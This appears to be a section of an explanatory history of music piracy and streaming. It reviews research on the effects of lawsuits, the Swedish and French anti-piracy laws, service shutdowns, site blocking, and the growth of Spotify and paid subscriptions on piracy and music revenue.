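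Measurements of what people did on their computers show a smaller fall, or none. According to comScore figures in China Daily, Kazaa's audience shrank by 15% in the year to November 2003 and WinMX's by 25%. BigChampagne, which counted users on the most popular networks, saw no fall of the kind Pew reported. Its chief executive told News On 6 that the peak number online at once had grown from 6.7 million in the autumn to more than 8.8 million early the next year. He suspected that people had become less willing to admit over the telephone that they downloaded music. BigChampagne's total probably included people abroad, whom the RIAA was not suing, but its growth would still be hard to reconcile with a true halving of American use.

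Some of the early decline may also have been seasonal. CNN Money (2003) reported that the number of music files shared by American households fell from 852 million in April 2003 to 655 million in June. The first lawsuits were months away, and file sharing tended to dip at certain times of year.

In *Impact of Legal Threats on Online Music Sharing Activity*, Bhattacharjee, Gopal and colleagues (2006) tracked more than 2,000 file sharers and found that legal threats made people share less. But a great deal of music was still available, and someone looking for a hit song would hardly have noticed the difference. In *Lesson Spurned*, Bachmann (2007) found that the campaign reduced music downloading, though this effect was slowly wearing off. It had almost no effect on participation in file-sharing networks, where people went on swapping films and software.

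### Sweden's 2009 law

The American lawsuits applied to the whole country at once, so it is hard to know what would have happened without them. Sweden offers a better test because its neighbours did not change their laws at the same time. On 1 April 2009 Sweden implemented a European directive known as IPRED, which allowed a copyright owner with evidence against an internet address to ask a court to make the internet provider name the customer. Courts would do this only for people who uploaded files or downloaded a lot of them. But users of BitTorrent, by then the most popular file-sharing system, uploaded pieces of a file while still downloading it, so most of them were at risk.

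Swedish internet traffic fell by 40% on the first day of the country's anti-piracy law. In *Piracy and music sales*, Adermon and Liang (2014) used a method called difference-in-differences, subtracting the change in Norway and Finland from the change in Sweden to remove seasonal swings and trends common to all three countries. They estimated that the law cut traffic by 16% and raised music sales by 36% over the first six months. After that, both effects almost disappeared.

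The 36% increase is relative to what sales would otherwise have been. CD sales had been falling, so the actual increase was smaller. In November, Beard (2009) reported in *Swedish music sales rise post-piracy* that sales were up 18% on the year.

An earlier draft, Adermon and Liang (2010), in *Piracy, Music and Movies*, has slightly different overall estimates but shows the effects by quarter.

| 2009 | Internet traffic | CDs and other physical music | Digital music |
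|---|---|---|---|
| April–June | −22.5% | +31% | +22.5% |
| July–September | −14% | +23% | +83% |
| October–December | −1.5% | +9% | +100% |

The last-quarter figures for traffic and physical music are statistically indistinguishable from zero, as is the first figure for digital music. The researchers found no significant effect when they repeated the analysis as if the law had started in Norway, or in Sweden a year early, which makes chance a less likely explanation for their results. Internet traffic is still a crude measure of music piracy because a film takes up far more data than an album, so the traffic figures probably reflect film copying more than song copying.

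By the time of the 2010 draft, no provider had handed over a customer's name under the law and no court had convicted anyone. Five audiobook publishers had asked for a customer's identity on the day the law took effect, and the record industry's association had filed a request in December, but every case went to appeal. Several providers had also announced that they would destroy the records linking IP addresses to customers. Swedes probably concluded that the risk was lower than they had feared. The draft describes earlier research that found a similar pattern in the United States, where file sharing fell when the RIAA announced its lawsuits and rose again after the RIAA said that only major offenders were at risk.

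The law also received unusual publicity. Less than three weeks after it took effect, a court convicted four operators of The Pirate Bay, the largest BitTorrent site, so some of the initial fear may have come from the trial.

### France's warning system

France's HADOPI law, named after the agency that ran it, was meant to frighten people more gradually. The agency emailed a warning to the holder of an internet account used for piracy, then sent a registered letter after a second offence. After a third offence within a year, it could refer the case to a judge, who could suspend the account for up to a month.

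*The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales* (Danaher, Smith and colleagues, 2014) uses weekly iTunes sales data from the four major labels to compare France with Britain, Germany, Italy, Spain and Belgium from July 2008 to May 2011. French sales moved in step with the others until March 2009, when the debate in parliament made the HADOPI law famous, and then pulled ahead. After that, the four labels sold an average of 491,000 songs a week in France, about 22% more than the estimated 401,000 without the law. The estimated gain for albums was about 25%. The gap lasted for the remaining two years of data, though it may have narrowed towards the end.

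The increase began suspiciously early. The law took effect in October 2009, and the agency sent its first warnings in September 2010. By the end of the study it had imposed no penalties. If HADOPI caused the increase, it did so mostly through news coverage of a punishment nobody had yet received. That is possible, since many people may have thought the law was already in force, but there could be other explanations.

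Techdirt's *iPhone Data Debunks Recording Industry's Report On How French Three Strikes Law* (2012) proposed that French iTunes sales had risen because the French were buying more iPhones, and iPhone owners buy songs from iTunes. Danaher and colleagues replied that ownership of Apple devices had grown about as fast in France as in the comparison countries. It had grown fastest in Spain, where iTunes sales did not grow faster than elsewhere.

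They also compared genres. If people were giving up piracy, sales should have grown most for the music they had pirated most. Sales of rap and hip hop rose by 30%, rock and pop by 17%, and classical, folk, Christian music and jazz by 7%. This order fits the prediction, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out equal gains. The iTunes data cannot show whether some of the new customers had previously bought CDs, which still made up about 80% of French music sales in 2011. The researchers doubted this because people who move from CDs to downloads tend to buy single songs, and album sales had risen as much as sales of single songs.

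If the estimate is right and independent labels did as well as the majors, the gain was worth about €13.8 million a year. Artists and labels would have received 70% of that, or less than €10 million, while HADOPI cost about €12 million to run, according to press reports. Sales outside iTunes could change this comparison in either direction. The labels supplied the data, and their international association, the IFPI, paid Danaher to present the results and write a non-technical version.

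### Closing LimeWire and Megaupload

Governments and courts could also target the services instead of their users. In May 2010 an American court ruled against LimeWire, one of the programs that had succeeded Napster, and in October it ordered the company to stop distributing its software. Oxera's *Going with the stream* (2016) reports that damages claims against LimeWire exceeded $40 billion. That was more than five times what the American recorded-music industry had earned in 2009, so it is not a useful estimate of the labels' actual losses. The closure's effect on legal services is hard to isolate, partly because Rhapsody cut its price for mobile listening in the same year.

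Megaupload is easier to study, though the evidence is about films. It was a "cyberlocker", a website where people stored files and shared the links. The US Department of Justice shut it down on 19 January 2012, and the 25 petabytes of data it held, much of it pirated films, disappeared with it.

Danaher and Smith (2014), in *Gone in 60 Seconds*, used weekly digital sales and rentals from three film studios in 12 countries to study the closure of Megaupload. The site closed everywhere at once, but it had been much more popular in some countries than others. In December 2011, about 17% of Spanish internet users visited it or its sister site, compared with under 2% of American users. After the closure, film sales rose by an additional 2.5 to 3.3% for each extra percentage point of a country's internet users who had used Megaupload. Danaher and Smith found no such pattern at the same time a year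 later. They estimated that the closure raised the studios' digital revenue by 6.5 to 8.5% over the next 18 weeks.

At the lower estimate, sales rose by about half in Spain and by 5% in the United States. Spaniards had been buying only about 2,400 of these films a week and Americans 166,000, so a large part of the total gain was in the United States, where the increase was inferred mostly from what happened in Spain, France, Belgium and Mexico. Eighteen weeks is also too short to tell whether people later found another cyberlocker.

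### Blocking sites in Britain

Shutting down a foreign site requires help from another country's police. It is simpler for a court to order internet providers to block their customers from reaching the site. The files stay online, however, and users can get around the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be in another country, or go to a different site.

British courts ordered the main internet providers to block The Pirate Bay in 2012, 19 more sites in 2013 and another 53 in 2014. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) examined all three rounds using records of a panel of internet users' computer activity. Because the blocks covered nearly everyone, the researchers had no unaffected group to study, so they compared people who had used the blocked sites heavily with people who had rarely used them,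 for three months before and three months after each round. They left out sites that carried only music, so the results mainly concern film and television.

| Blocked | What happened to piracy | Visits to paid streaming sites |
|---|---|---|
| The Pirate Bay, May 2012 | Heavy users went to other torrent sites and VPNs | No lasting increase |
| 19 sites, November 2013 | Fewer visits to cyberlockers; no fall at other torrent sites | About 8% higher |
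| 53 sites, November 2014 | Fewer visits even to sites that remained open | 7 to 12% higher |

The heaviest users of The Pirate Bay visited it 231 times a month before internet providers blocked it and 12 times a month afterwards. Their monthly visits to other torrent sites rose from 80 to 103. The extra visits replaced only a fraction of those lost, but one visit can produce many downloads. These users did not turn to paid services. In the Netherlands, where providers also blocked The Pirate Bay, another study found no lasting fall in piracy. When German authorities closed Kino.to, a site that linked to pirated films stored elsewhere, new link sites replaced it.

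Danaher and colleagues attribute the difference to how hard it is to find a replacement. Most people who use one piracy site know of another, but if 19 or 53 popular sites disappear together, a user may have to find an unfamiliar one, learn how it works and risk malware. Some users would then find it easier to use Netflix. Behaviour in 2013 is some evidence against another explanation, that the larger rounds of blocking frightened people. If they had, users should have avoided torrent sites as well as cyberlockers, and they did not. However, heavy users of the blocked sites were already moving to other torrent sites before the block, which weakens this evidence.

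Blocking may also have worked better after 2012 partly because users had somewhere legal to go. Netflix had opened in Britain in January 2012, four months before the Pirate Bay block, and paid streaming was still new to most people. Even in 2014 the gains were modest, at about one extra visit to a paid service every four to six months for each person affected.

These researchers work with a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that receives unrestricted funding from the film studios' trade association. Danaher told TorrentFreak that studios which supply data through the centre cannot stop him from publishing his results (*Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds*).

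### How far piracy fell before streaming

The available figures show no country where music piracy fell a long way, and stayed down, before licensed streaming was widely available. If enforcement alone had ended piracy, there should be at least one such country. The figures measure different things, so the sizes of the falls are not comparable.

| Country | Change in piracy | Enforcement | Licensed streaming |
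|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Downloaders fell from 35 million to 18 million in 2003, then rose to 23 million, including legal downloaders | Lawsuits from September 2003 | All five major labels on Rhapsody from 2002; Spotify from 2011 |
| Sweden | Traffic fell 16% for six months in 2009, then recovered | IPRED, April 2009 | Spotify from 2008 |
| France | File sharing fell 26% after HADOPI, according to the IFPI | HADOPI, 2009 | Spotify from 2008 |
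| Norway | Illegal sharing of songs fell more than 80% from 2008 to 2012 | No equivalent of IPRED in 2009 | Spotify from 2008 |
| United Kingdom | Share of people who had downloaded music illegally fell from 31% in 2012 to 26% in 2015 | Site blocking from 2011 | Spotify from 2008 |

The United States comes closest, because its fall in 2003 happened eight years before Spotify arrived there. But the fall was brief, and the other measurements suggest that it was much smaller than Pew's survey indicated. Norway is the hardest case for supporters of enforcement to explain. It had the largest fall in the table but no reform in 2009 like Sweden's, which is why Adermon and Liang could use it as a comparison. The Norwegian figure is less certain than the others, since Oxera took it from a newspaper report and gives it with some caution.

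Oxera doubted that the threat of punishment explained much of the decline in Europe, since many people considered the risk minimal. It thought the more likely causes were blocking, which made piracy more time-consuming, and the growth of legal streaming.

### Enforcement and legal services together

Supporters of enforcement reasonably reply that it may work best in combination with good legal services. A small extra risk or inconvenience may be enough to make someone switch when the legal service is nearly as good as piracy, but not when it has few songs and many restrictions. Each person who leaves a file-sharing network also makes it slightly worse for the rest, because there are fewer people to copy from.

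Sweden provides some evidence for this. Digital music sales were still rising at the end of 2009, after file sharing had apparently recovered. Adermon and Liang suggest that the law pushed people to try streaming and that many of them kept the habit. In a June 2009 survey, 60% of those who had shared files said the law had made them stop or cut back. Of those who had stopped or cut back, 49% were using free, ad-funded streaming instead, 17% were buying more music, and only 2% were paying for a subscription. In a survey a year later, 56% of Swedes who were sharing less named Spotify as a reason, and 34% named the law.

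The law may have led some of those users to Spotify. But Spotify was also growing quickly in Sweden, its home country, for other reasons. If Swedes took to it sooner than Norwegians and Finns did, a comparison with Norway and Finland cannot separate the law's effect from that growth. The free version was still available only by invitation in 2009, which may be why digital sales took a few months to respond. Even so, Swedes who gave up BitTorrent that spring had a better alternative than Americans who had given up Kazaa six years earlier.

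## 2008–2015: Spotify's country-by-country launch and the evidence that streaming displaced piracy

In 2009, many Swedes turned to Spotify, which Daniel Ek and Martin Lorentzon had founded in Stockholm in 2006. It had opened in Sweden, Britain, France and several other European countries in October 2008, during a long slump in music revenue. Spotify later told investors that worldwide revenue from recorded music had fallen from $23.8 billion in 1999 to $16.9 billion in 2008. Ek did not expect the courts to reverse the decline. "You can never legislate away from piracy," he told the Telegraph in 2010, as quoted in Water & Music's *From Napster to now*. He thought the only solution was a service that was better than piracy and also paid the music industry.

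### What Spotify offered

Rhapsody had streamed songs from all the major labels since 2002, six years before Spotify launched. The biggest difference was that Spotify let people listen for free with advertisements. It was also faster than file sharing. File sharers had to search, choose a copy, wait for it to download and hope it was the right song, whereas Spotify began playing a song almost as soon as the user clicked. This was partly because it fetched pieces of songs from other users' computers, as file-sharing programs do, but with the labels' permission. By the middle of the 2010s, Spotify had about 30 million songs, roughly as many as the iTunes Store, according to *Changing Their Tune* (Datta, Knox and Bronnenberg, 2018).

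In 2011, Spotify's free version worked only on computers, and after six months the company capped the number of songs a user could play. Listening on a phone required the $9.99 plan. Spotify later let free users listen on phones, but only in shuffled order.

*Streaming Reaches Flood Stage* (Aguiar and Waldfogel, 2015) sets out a simple model of how a subscription competes with piracy. A song is worth v to a listener and costs p to buy, and g represents the effort, risk and guilt of pirating it. The listener buys or pirates the song depending on whether p or g is lower, and goes without if both exceed v. Lawsuits and site blocking work by raising g.

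Once a subscriber has paid the monthly fee, each additional song costs nothing. People subscribe if the value of all the songs, minus the fee, is greater than what they gain from buying and pirating songs one by one. The label can therefore earn something from songs that a listener likes too little to buy. Listeners who don't mind piracy at all (g = 0) will never pay, though they may use a free tier if it saves them trouble.

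### Why Americans waited until 2011

Spotify's European licences did not cover the United States, so it had to negotiate again with each of the four major labels. Those talks were private, but the free tier was probably the main obstacle. WHYY's *Spotify cops to its problems, reveals massive ambitions of its founder* describes a years-long battle over free listening between Ek and Lucian Grainge, the head of Universal. Grainge wanted everyone to pay, because he thought free streaming made music seem less valuable and because nearly all the money came from subscribers. Ek wanted to keep free listening because it would bring in as many users as possible. Even in 2018, Spotify warned investors that it might need the labels' consent to improve its free service.

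The labels also had more to lose in the United States if a free service took customers from iTunes. In 2013 Americans bought about 73 downloads a week for every 1,000 people, while Swedes bought six. Aguiar and Waldfogel add that the labels were in a weak position to hold out together, because each wanted its own songs played even if all of them would have earned more by refusing. The labels couldn't push the price very high either, since a subscription at $25 a month might have sent people back to piracy.

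Spotify had its own reason to grow slowly, because it owed royalties whenever a free user played a song. It opened by invitation only in both Europe and the United States. Goodwater Capital's *Investment Thesis* describes this as a way to control royalty costs while making people keener to join.

By late September 2011, about ten weeks after its American launch, Spotify had 1.4 million US users, according to a Billboard source cited by Nieva. About 170,000 of them, or 12%, paid $4.99 or $9.99 a month. Rhapsody had nearly five times as many paying customers, 800,000 at $10 a month, and its president still called it "by far the largest" on-demand service.

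That month Facebook announced that its 800 million users would soon be able to post the songs they were playing, which friends could then play immediately. In the Bass model, this should have raised q, the rate at which existing users bring in new ones. Rhapsody's president expected this to favour the service with the most customers, which he believed was Rhapsody. Instead, Spotify's worldwide audience quadrupled between January 2012 and January 2015 to 60 million people, of whom 15 million paid.

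### Streaming and file sharing in 21 countries

Because Spotify grew at different speeds in different countries, researchers could check whether piracy fell faster where streaming rose faster. In April 2013 the company began publishing the weekly number of plays for its 50 most popular songs in each country. Aguiar and Waldfogel matched these figures with weekly download sales in 21 countries and with weekly BitTorrent downloads of music by 8,000 artists. All three sets of data were available from April to December 2013. Their main equation was

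y(c,t) = a(c) + b(t) + α × s(c,t) + error

Here y(c,t) is the number of tracks people pirated in country c in week t, and s(c,t) is the number of plays of Spotify's top 50. The term a(c) removes lasting differences between countries, such as population, and b(t) removes anything that affects every country in the same week, such as Christmas. The coefficient α measures how much piracy changes with each additional play of a top-50 song.

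The estimate of α was −0.238, or 0.238 fewer unpaid downloads for each top-50 stream. To convert this into an effect per stream of any song, Aguiar and Waldfogel estimated how much listening the top 50 left out. Spotify paid rights holders $1 billion in 2014, at between $0.006 and $0.0084 a stream, which implies 2.3 to 3.2 billion streams a week. The top 50 songs accounted for 247 million in one week of November 2014, so total listening was roughly 11.2 times as large. Dividing −0.238 by 11.2 gives −0.021, or one fewer unpaid download for every 47 streams.

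Reading this as a causal effect assumes that Spotify was growing because it was new, and not because of something else that also affected piracy. That is reasonable for a service spreading as quickly as Spotify was in 2013, but the equation cannot remove changes that happened in only one country, such as the British court orders of that year that blocked piracy sites. In the American data alone, the effect is statistically indistinguishable from zero once Aguiar and Waldfogel allow for a steady trend over time. BitTorrent was also only one source of pirated music, so some of the missing downloads may have moved elsewhere.

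### Why the results for individual artists point the other way

When Aguiar and Waldfogel compared artists instead of countries, they got the opposite result. Among the 279 artists they could match across the data, those with more streams in a given country and week also had more pirated downloads. Sales were also positively correlated with streams, with one additional purchase for every 14 additional streams among 714 songs.

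Popularity is the most likely reason, as it was in the early research on file sharing, because people stream, buy and pirate a hit more in the same week. The researchers controlled for changes in each song's worldwide popularity, but not for sudden popularity in a single country, such as Norway. The country totals mostly avoid this problem because one hit tends to replace another, and total demand for music changes much less than demand for any one song.

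Even a real effect on individual songs could be a misleading guide to total sales. The internet radio company Pandora stopped playing particular songs in randomly chosen parts of the United States, and sales of those songs were 2% lower there. Since Pandora chose the areas at random, the songs' popularity can't explain the difference. But listeners who buy a song after hearing it may be buying it instead of another, which would leave total sales unchanged. The economist Stan Liebowitz had argued that radio in the 1920s may have helped the songs that stations played while total record sales collapsed. Aguiar and Waldfogel note that radio and record sales later grew together for fifty years, so that example is open to dispute.

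The question for the music industry is what happens when people adopt streaming at all, so the country totals are the better guide.

### Did streaming pay for the sales it replaced?

Some of Spotify's users had been buying music, and their purchases fell. For this part of the study, Aguiar and Waldfogel used American sales data from April 2013 to March 2015, a longer period that included Spotify's rapid growth in 2014. They estimated that every 137 streams replaced one paid download.

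Rights holders kept about 70% of the average download price of $1.17, or $0.82. The 137 streams that displaced one download earned them $0.96, at about $0.007 a stream. They therefore gained 14 cents for each lost download, which the researchers considered close enough to zero to call streaming revenue-neutral.

A Billboard article called the study wrong, partly because its estimated rate of lost sales did not exactly match the rate at which streaming would break even. Waldfogel replied in *Getting our name on a billboard* (Digitopoly, 2015) that both rates were uncertain and that their plausible ranges overlapped. The 95% confidence interval for the estimate runs from about 118 to 164 streams per lost download. He also doubted that $0.007 per stream was too low, since the cellist Zoe Keating had reported receiving about $0.004.

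| Sales estimate | Payment per stream | Streams per lost download | Streaming revenue | Lost download revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2013–15 | $0.0084 (Spotify's highest figure) | 137 | $1.15 | $0.82 |
| United States, 2013–15 | $0.007 | 137 | $0.96 | $0.82 |
| United States, 2013–15 | $0.006 (Spotify's lowest figure) | 137 | $0.82 | $0.82 |
| United States, 2013–15 | $0.004 (Keating) | 137 | $0.55 | $0.82 |
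| 21 countries, 2013 | $0.007 | 49 | $0.34 | $0.82 |

The last row uses the same countries and months as the piracy estimate. In those data, streaming replaced purchases about as fast as it replaced piracy, with one lost sale for every 49 streams and one fewer pirated track for every 47. Combining the 47 with the 137, which comes from different data, would wrongly suggest that Spotify prevented three pirated downloads for each sale it displaced. The figure of 49 is also fragile, because the loss of sales disappears when the United States is left out. The American estimate has no other country for comparison, so anything else that reduced download sales as Spotify grew, such as YouTube, would make Spotify's effect on sales look larger than it was.

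The calculation also omits CDs. In the American data, one CD sale was lost for every 1,667 streams. Those streams would have earned $11.67, of which about $10 would offset 12 lost downloads. The remaining $1.67 is much less than labels earned from a CD. Counting CDs would therefore turn the small gain into a loss, although the CD estimate is less precise and CD sales had been falling long before Spotify arrived. By contrast, *Displacement and complementarity in the recorded music industry* (Ivaldi, Nicolle and colleagues, 2023) found that in France streaming reduced downloads of the same track but increased an artist's sales of CDs and other physical formats.

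The published version, *As streaming reaches flood stage, does it stimulate or depress music sales?* (Aguiar and Waldfogel, 2018), measures the combined effect of several streaming services because the data could not separate them. It still finds that streaming replaced piracy and left revenue roughly unchanged. But it puts the average payment at $2.14 per thousand streams, less than a third of the earlier $7. At that rate, about 380 streams earn as much as one download, so revenue could only have held steady if each stream replaced far fewer sales than in the 2015 version. The comparison of $0.96 with $0.82 therefore applies to Spotify under the 2015 assumptions, not to streaming in general.

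### What listeners spent, and what countries earned

A study of individual listeners helps explain these gains and losses. In *On-demand streaming services and music industry revenues*, Wlömert and Papies (2016) followed more than 2,500 music consumers in Germany from January 2012 to February 2013, a period that included Spotify's launch there. They compared the same people before and after they began streaming, so that they would not mistake lasting differences between Spotify users and other people for an effect of Spotify.

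*Streaming services are a blessing and a curse for the music industry* (University of Tübingen, 2016) found that people who took up free streaming cut their spending on other music by 11%, and those who paid for a subscription cut theirs by almost 25%. Subscription fees more than made up for the lost spending. A subscriber paying €10 a month brings in €120 a year, which is more than the industry loses from anyone who had been spending up to €480 a year on music. Free users brought in extra money only if they had bought little music before. The researchers, Wlömert and Papies, estimated that streaming increased the industry's revenue overall. They recommended using the free tier to attract subscribers and keeping it clearly worse than the paid one, for example by holding back new releases.

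The same researchers, Wlömert and Papies, then estimated how revenue changed after iTunes and Spotify opened in each country. Their 2019 paper, *International Heterogeneity in the Associations of New Business Models and Broadband Internet*, used data from 36 countries for 1996 to 2017, covering about 95% of the world market. The estimates allow for broadband, income, prices and each country's own trend.

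| After the opening of | Revenue from CDs and other physical music | Total revenue, including downloads and streaming |
|---|---|---|
| iTunes | About 32% lower | About 11% lower |
| Spotify | About 52% lower | About 1% higher, indistinguishable from zero |

Spotify is associated with a larger fall in CD revenue than iTunes, but streaming income made up for that fall, while download income did not do the same after iTunes. One likely reason is that iTunes let people buy one song instead of an album. In most countries music revenue stopped falling after Spotify arrived, but by 2017 it had recovered only a little of the loss.

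Wlömert and Papies avoid calling these effects causal. In many countries, Spotify launched after CD sales had been falling for a decade. If the slump was nearing its end anyway, Spotify would look like the cause of a recovery that would have happened without it. They also suggest, though they admit it is conjecture, that piracy may have spread as far as it did because the labels were too slow to offer an attractive legal service.

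### How much of the decline in piracy was due to streaming?

In a second part of the 2019 study, Wlömert and Papies examined BitTorrent downloads of 1,628 artists in 47 countries over 135 weeks between 2012 and 2014. An unnamed streaming company gave them its weekly user counts for each country. A 1% increase in users was associated with 0.112% less piracy. The result held when they added a comparison group of countries that the service had not yet reached. The relationship was close to zero in many countries, and the researchers conclude that streaming reduced piracy mainly in rich ones, although income explained little of the variation in their model.

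This effect is modest. If the number of users quadruples, as Spotify's did worldwide in the three years to January 2015, the estimate implies about 14% less piracy.

Surveys show much larger falls. Besides the drop of more than 80% in Norway between 2008 and 2012, Oxera reports that the number of tracks Britons downloaded illegally fell by nearly 40% between 2013 and 2015. The share of people who had downloaded music illegally fell much less, from 31% to 26% over three years, so most of the British decline came from people pirating less rather than stopping. Water & Music reports that the polling company YouGov found a fall in music piracy from 18% in 2013 to 10% in 2018. YouGov's starting figure is well below the 31% in the other British survey, a sign of how much the results depend on the question asked.

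| Evidence | What it compares | Change in piracy |
|---|---|---|
| Aguiar and Waldfogel, 21 countries, 2013 | Countries where Spotify grew faster and slower | One fewer pirated track per 47 streams |
| Wlömert and Papies, 47 countries, 2012–14 | Countries where streaming grew faster and slower | 0.112% less for every 1% more users |
| Norwegian survey | 2008 and 2012 | More than 80% fewer songs |
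| British survey | 2013 and 2015 | Nearly 40% fewer tracks |
| YouGov | 2013 and 2018 | From 18% to 10% |

Only the first two rows come from studies designed to separate streaming from other causes. The surveys compare piracy in the same country at two dates, so they also include the effects of site blocking, of people becoming less willing to admit to piracy, and of a shift from file sharing to free music on YouTube. In 2013 Norwegians streamed about 15 times as much per head from Spotify's top 50 as Britons did, and reported piracy fell more in Norway, as expected if streaming displaced it. But this is weak evidence because it covers only two countries, measured in different years.

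However, Datta and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Aguiar in which free streaming led heavy users to visit both legal and illegal download sites more often, perhaps because they wanted to keep songs they had discovered. On balance, the evidence suggests that streaming reduced piracy, though probably by less than the surveys indicate, and that some free users continued to pirate music.

### Why did streaming take so long?

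Streaming took 15 years, from 2001 to 2016, to earn half of American music revenue. The possible explanations are price, people's attachment to owning music, and the lack of licences, a free tier, smartphones and mobile data. Nobody has directly tested these explanations against one another, but some facts fit certain ones much better than others.

A fall in the basic price cannot explain much of streaming's growth. Rhapsody charged $9.95 a month in 2002 and Spotify charged $9.99 in 2011, which was about a fifth less after inflation. Yahoo had offered a similar service for $5 in 2005, but it attracted few people. Rhapsody's price cut for mobile listening may have helped, but its effect is hard to separate from the spread of smartphones.

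Rhapsody was a poor product before July 2002, and Americans could not use Spotify before July 2011, because the services lacked licences. In the nine years between, Americans could stream songs from every major label but very few did, so missing licences cannot explain the low use in that period. The labels did, however, withhold permission to offer the songs free. A free tier was impossible without that permission, so the licensing and free-tier explanations overlap.

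Spotify's uptake also varied widely among countries where it launched at the same time. The figures below are Aguiar and Waldfogel's weekly averages for April to December 2013.

| Country | Spotify opened | Plays of Spotify's top 50 per 1,000 people | Downloads bought per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 2008 | 2,275 | 6 |
| Norway | 2008 | 2,263 | 21 |
| United Kingdom | 2008 | 154 | 49 |
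| France | 2008 | 34 | 10 |
| United States | 2011 | 106 | 73 |

Five years after Spotify launched in Britain and two years after it launched in the United States, Britons streamed about 45% more per head than Americans. That is a small lead for a head start of nearly three years, so launching earlier in America might have shortened the lag by less than the head start. Britain and the United States also bought the most downloads, and people who were happy with iTunes may have seen little reason to switch. France does not fit this pattern, as the French bought few downloads and also used Spotify very little, but these figures leave out Deezer, a popular French service. It is also possible that Swedes bought few downloads because they were already streaming.

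How much people play their own music collections after they start streaming is a better test of their attachment to ownership. Datta and colleagues used data from a music recommendation service that logged what its members played on any device or program. They compared 448 people who began using Spotify in 2014 or 2015 with 448 similar people who did not. Six months or more after joining, the new users played 28% less music on iTunes and 37% less on three other programs that mainly play stored files, while their total listening was 49% higher. They also listened to about a third more artists each week.

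These people kept using their collections but still did a lot of new listening on Spotify. The sample was young, with an average age of 22, and mostly male, so it may understate how attached older people were to their CDs. It also cannot measure the attachment of people who never tried Spotify. During the study, nearly three times as many eligible members stayed off Spotify as joined it. Ownership probably did less to stop people from trying streaming than to keep CD and download revenue high, and so delay the year when streaming earned half of total revenue.

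The free tier is the best-supported explanation for how quickly people began to use Spotify. In the United States it attracted 1.4 million users in about ten weeks, while Rhapsody took ten years to reach a million subscribers with a similar catalogue and price. Rhapsody's earlier free trials had lasted only two weeks or 60 days and required a credit card. Free access also seems to have mattered in Sweden. In 2009, before most people had smartphones, far more of the Swedes who cut back on file sharing turned to free streaming than to a subscription.

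Free users did not bring in much money directly, but many later paid. Spotify described the free tier as a source of subscribers and an option for people who could not or would not pay. More than 60% of new subscribers since February 2014, when Spotify began keeping track, came from the free tier, according to company figures from 2018 that Renaissance Capital repeats. Some of them might have subscribed without it, since people who already intend to subscribe may try the free version first.

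Smartphones better explain why people began to pay. In 2011 the free version of Spotify worked only on computers, and mobile listening was one of the main features a $9.99 subscription added. Rhapsody's president told Nieva that its users played 30% more music on mobile devices than on desktop computers, and the company's growth resumed only when it moved to phones.

Apple's experience also suggests that phones did more than the free tier to attract subscribers. Apple Music opened in June 2015 at $9.99 a month, with a three-month trial but no permanent free version. By the end of 2017 Spotify had 71 million subscribers and believed this was nearly double Apple's total, which would put Apple above 35 million. Apple put the service on every new iPhone. Rhapsody had offered a similar service at the same price in 2002, when almost nobody owned a phone that could play it.

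## 2015–2026: Streaming became the normal way to pay for music

When Apple Music opened at the end of June 2015, few Americans paid for streaming. The country averaged 10.8 million paid subscriptions that year, about one for every thirty residents, according to Friedlander's *News and Notes on 2015 RIAA Shipment and Revenue Statistics*. Ten years later it had 106.5 million, about one for every three. American music revenue stayed at about $7 billion a year from 2010 to 2015 but reached $17.7 billion in 2024, according to Bass's *2024 Year-End Revenue Report* (2025). After inflation, 2024 revenue was still about a third lower than in 1999.

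### US subscriptions from 2005 to 2025

The RIAA's published subscription counts start in 2005. Each is an average over the year, so it is lower than the year-end total when subscriptions are growing.

| Year | Paid subscriptions (millions) | Streaming's share of US revenue | Changes in counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 1.3 | – | |
| 2006 | 1.7 | – | |
| 2007 | 1.8 | 3% | |
| 2008 | 1.6 | 4% | |
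| 2009 | 1.2 | 5% | |
| 2010 | 1.5 | 7% | |
| 2011 | 1.8 | 9% | Revenue includes free on-demand streaming from here on |
| 2012 | 3.4 | 15% | |
| 2013 | 6.1 | 21% | Later revised to 6.2 |
| 2014 | 7.7 | 27% | |
| 2015 | 10.8 | 34% | |
| 2016 | 22.6 | 51% | Count leaves out "limited tier" plans; later revised to 22.7 |
| 2017 | 35.3 | 65% | |
| 2018 | 46.9 | 75% | First published as 50.2 |
| 2019 | 60.4 | 80% | |
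| 2020 | 75.5 | 83% | |
| 2021 | 84.0 | 83% | |
| 2022 | 92.0 | 84% | |
| 2023 | 96.8 | 84% | |
| 2024 | 100.0 | 84% | |
| 2025 | 106.5 | 82% | Revenue at wholesale instead of retail value |

The most important change in the count came in 2016, when the RIAA separated full subscriptions from "limited tier" plans, which the count leaves out. Limited-tier plans are cheaper or bundled services, such as the music included with Amazon Prime, that have a smaller catalogue or restrict devices or choice of song. If earlier counts included any of these plans, the real increase in 2016 was larger than the table shows.

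The RIAA counts a family plan as one subscription however many people use it, according to Friedlander's *Year-End 2020 RIAA Revenue Statistics*. The RIAA also revises its figures. Friedlander's *Year-End 2019 RIAA Music Revenues Report* cut the 2018 count by 3.3 million subscriptions, more than the total for 2011.

The way the revenue shares are measured also changes over time. Friedlander's *News and Notes on 2012 RIAA Music Industry Shipment and Revenue Statistics* added free, ad-funded services such as YouTube to the totals, which raised streaming's share for 2011 from about 8% to 9%. Streaming's share appears to fall from 84% in 2024 to 82% in 2025 because the figures switch to wholesale values, but at wholesale values it was 82% in both years.

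Streaming passed one paid subscription for every ten residents in 2017, 16 years after Rhapsody launched and six years after Spotify arrived in the United States. Paid subscriptions, not counting free streaming or internet radio, first brought in more than half of the industry's revenue in 2018.

Streaming's share of revenue stopped rising in about 2020, although the country added another 31 million subscriptions over the next five years. Vinyl helped hold the share down. Its wholesale revenue reached $1.04 billion in 2025, more than three times that of CDs. Downloads fell from 43% of revenue in 2012 to 2% in 2024.

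Many people also streamed without paying. In 2019 more than 100 million Americans used free on-demand services. They streamed over 500 billion songs on them, but this brought in only 8% of the industry's revenue.

### Why subscriptions doubled in 2016

Subscriptions grew by 40% in 2015 and by 109% in 2016. Friedlander credited new and existing services, and pointed out that 2016 was Apple Music's first full year of results.

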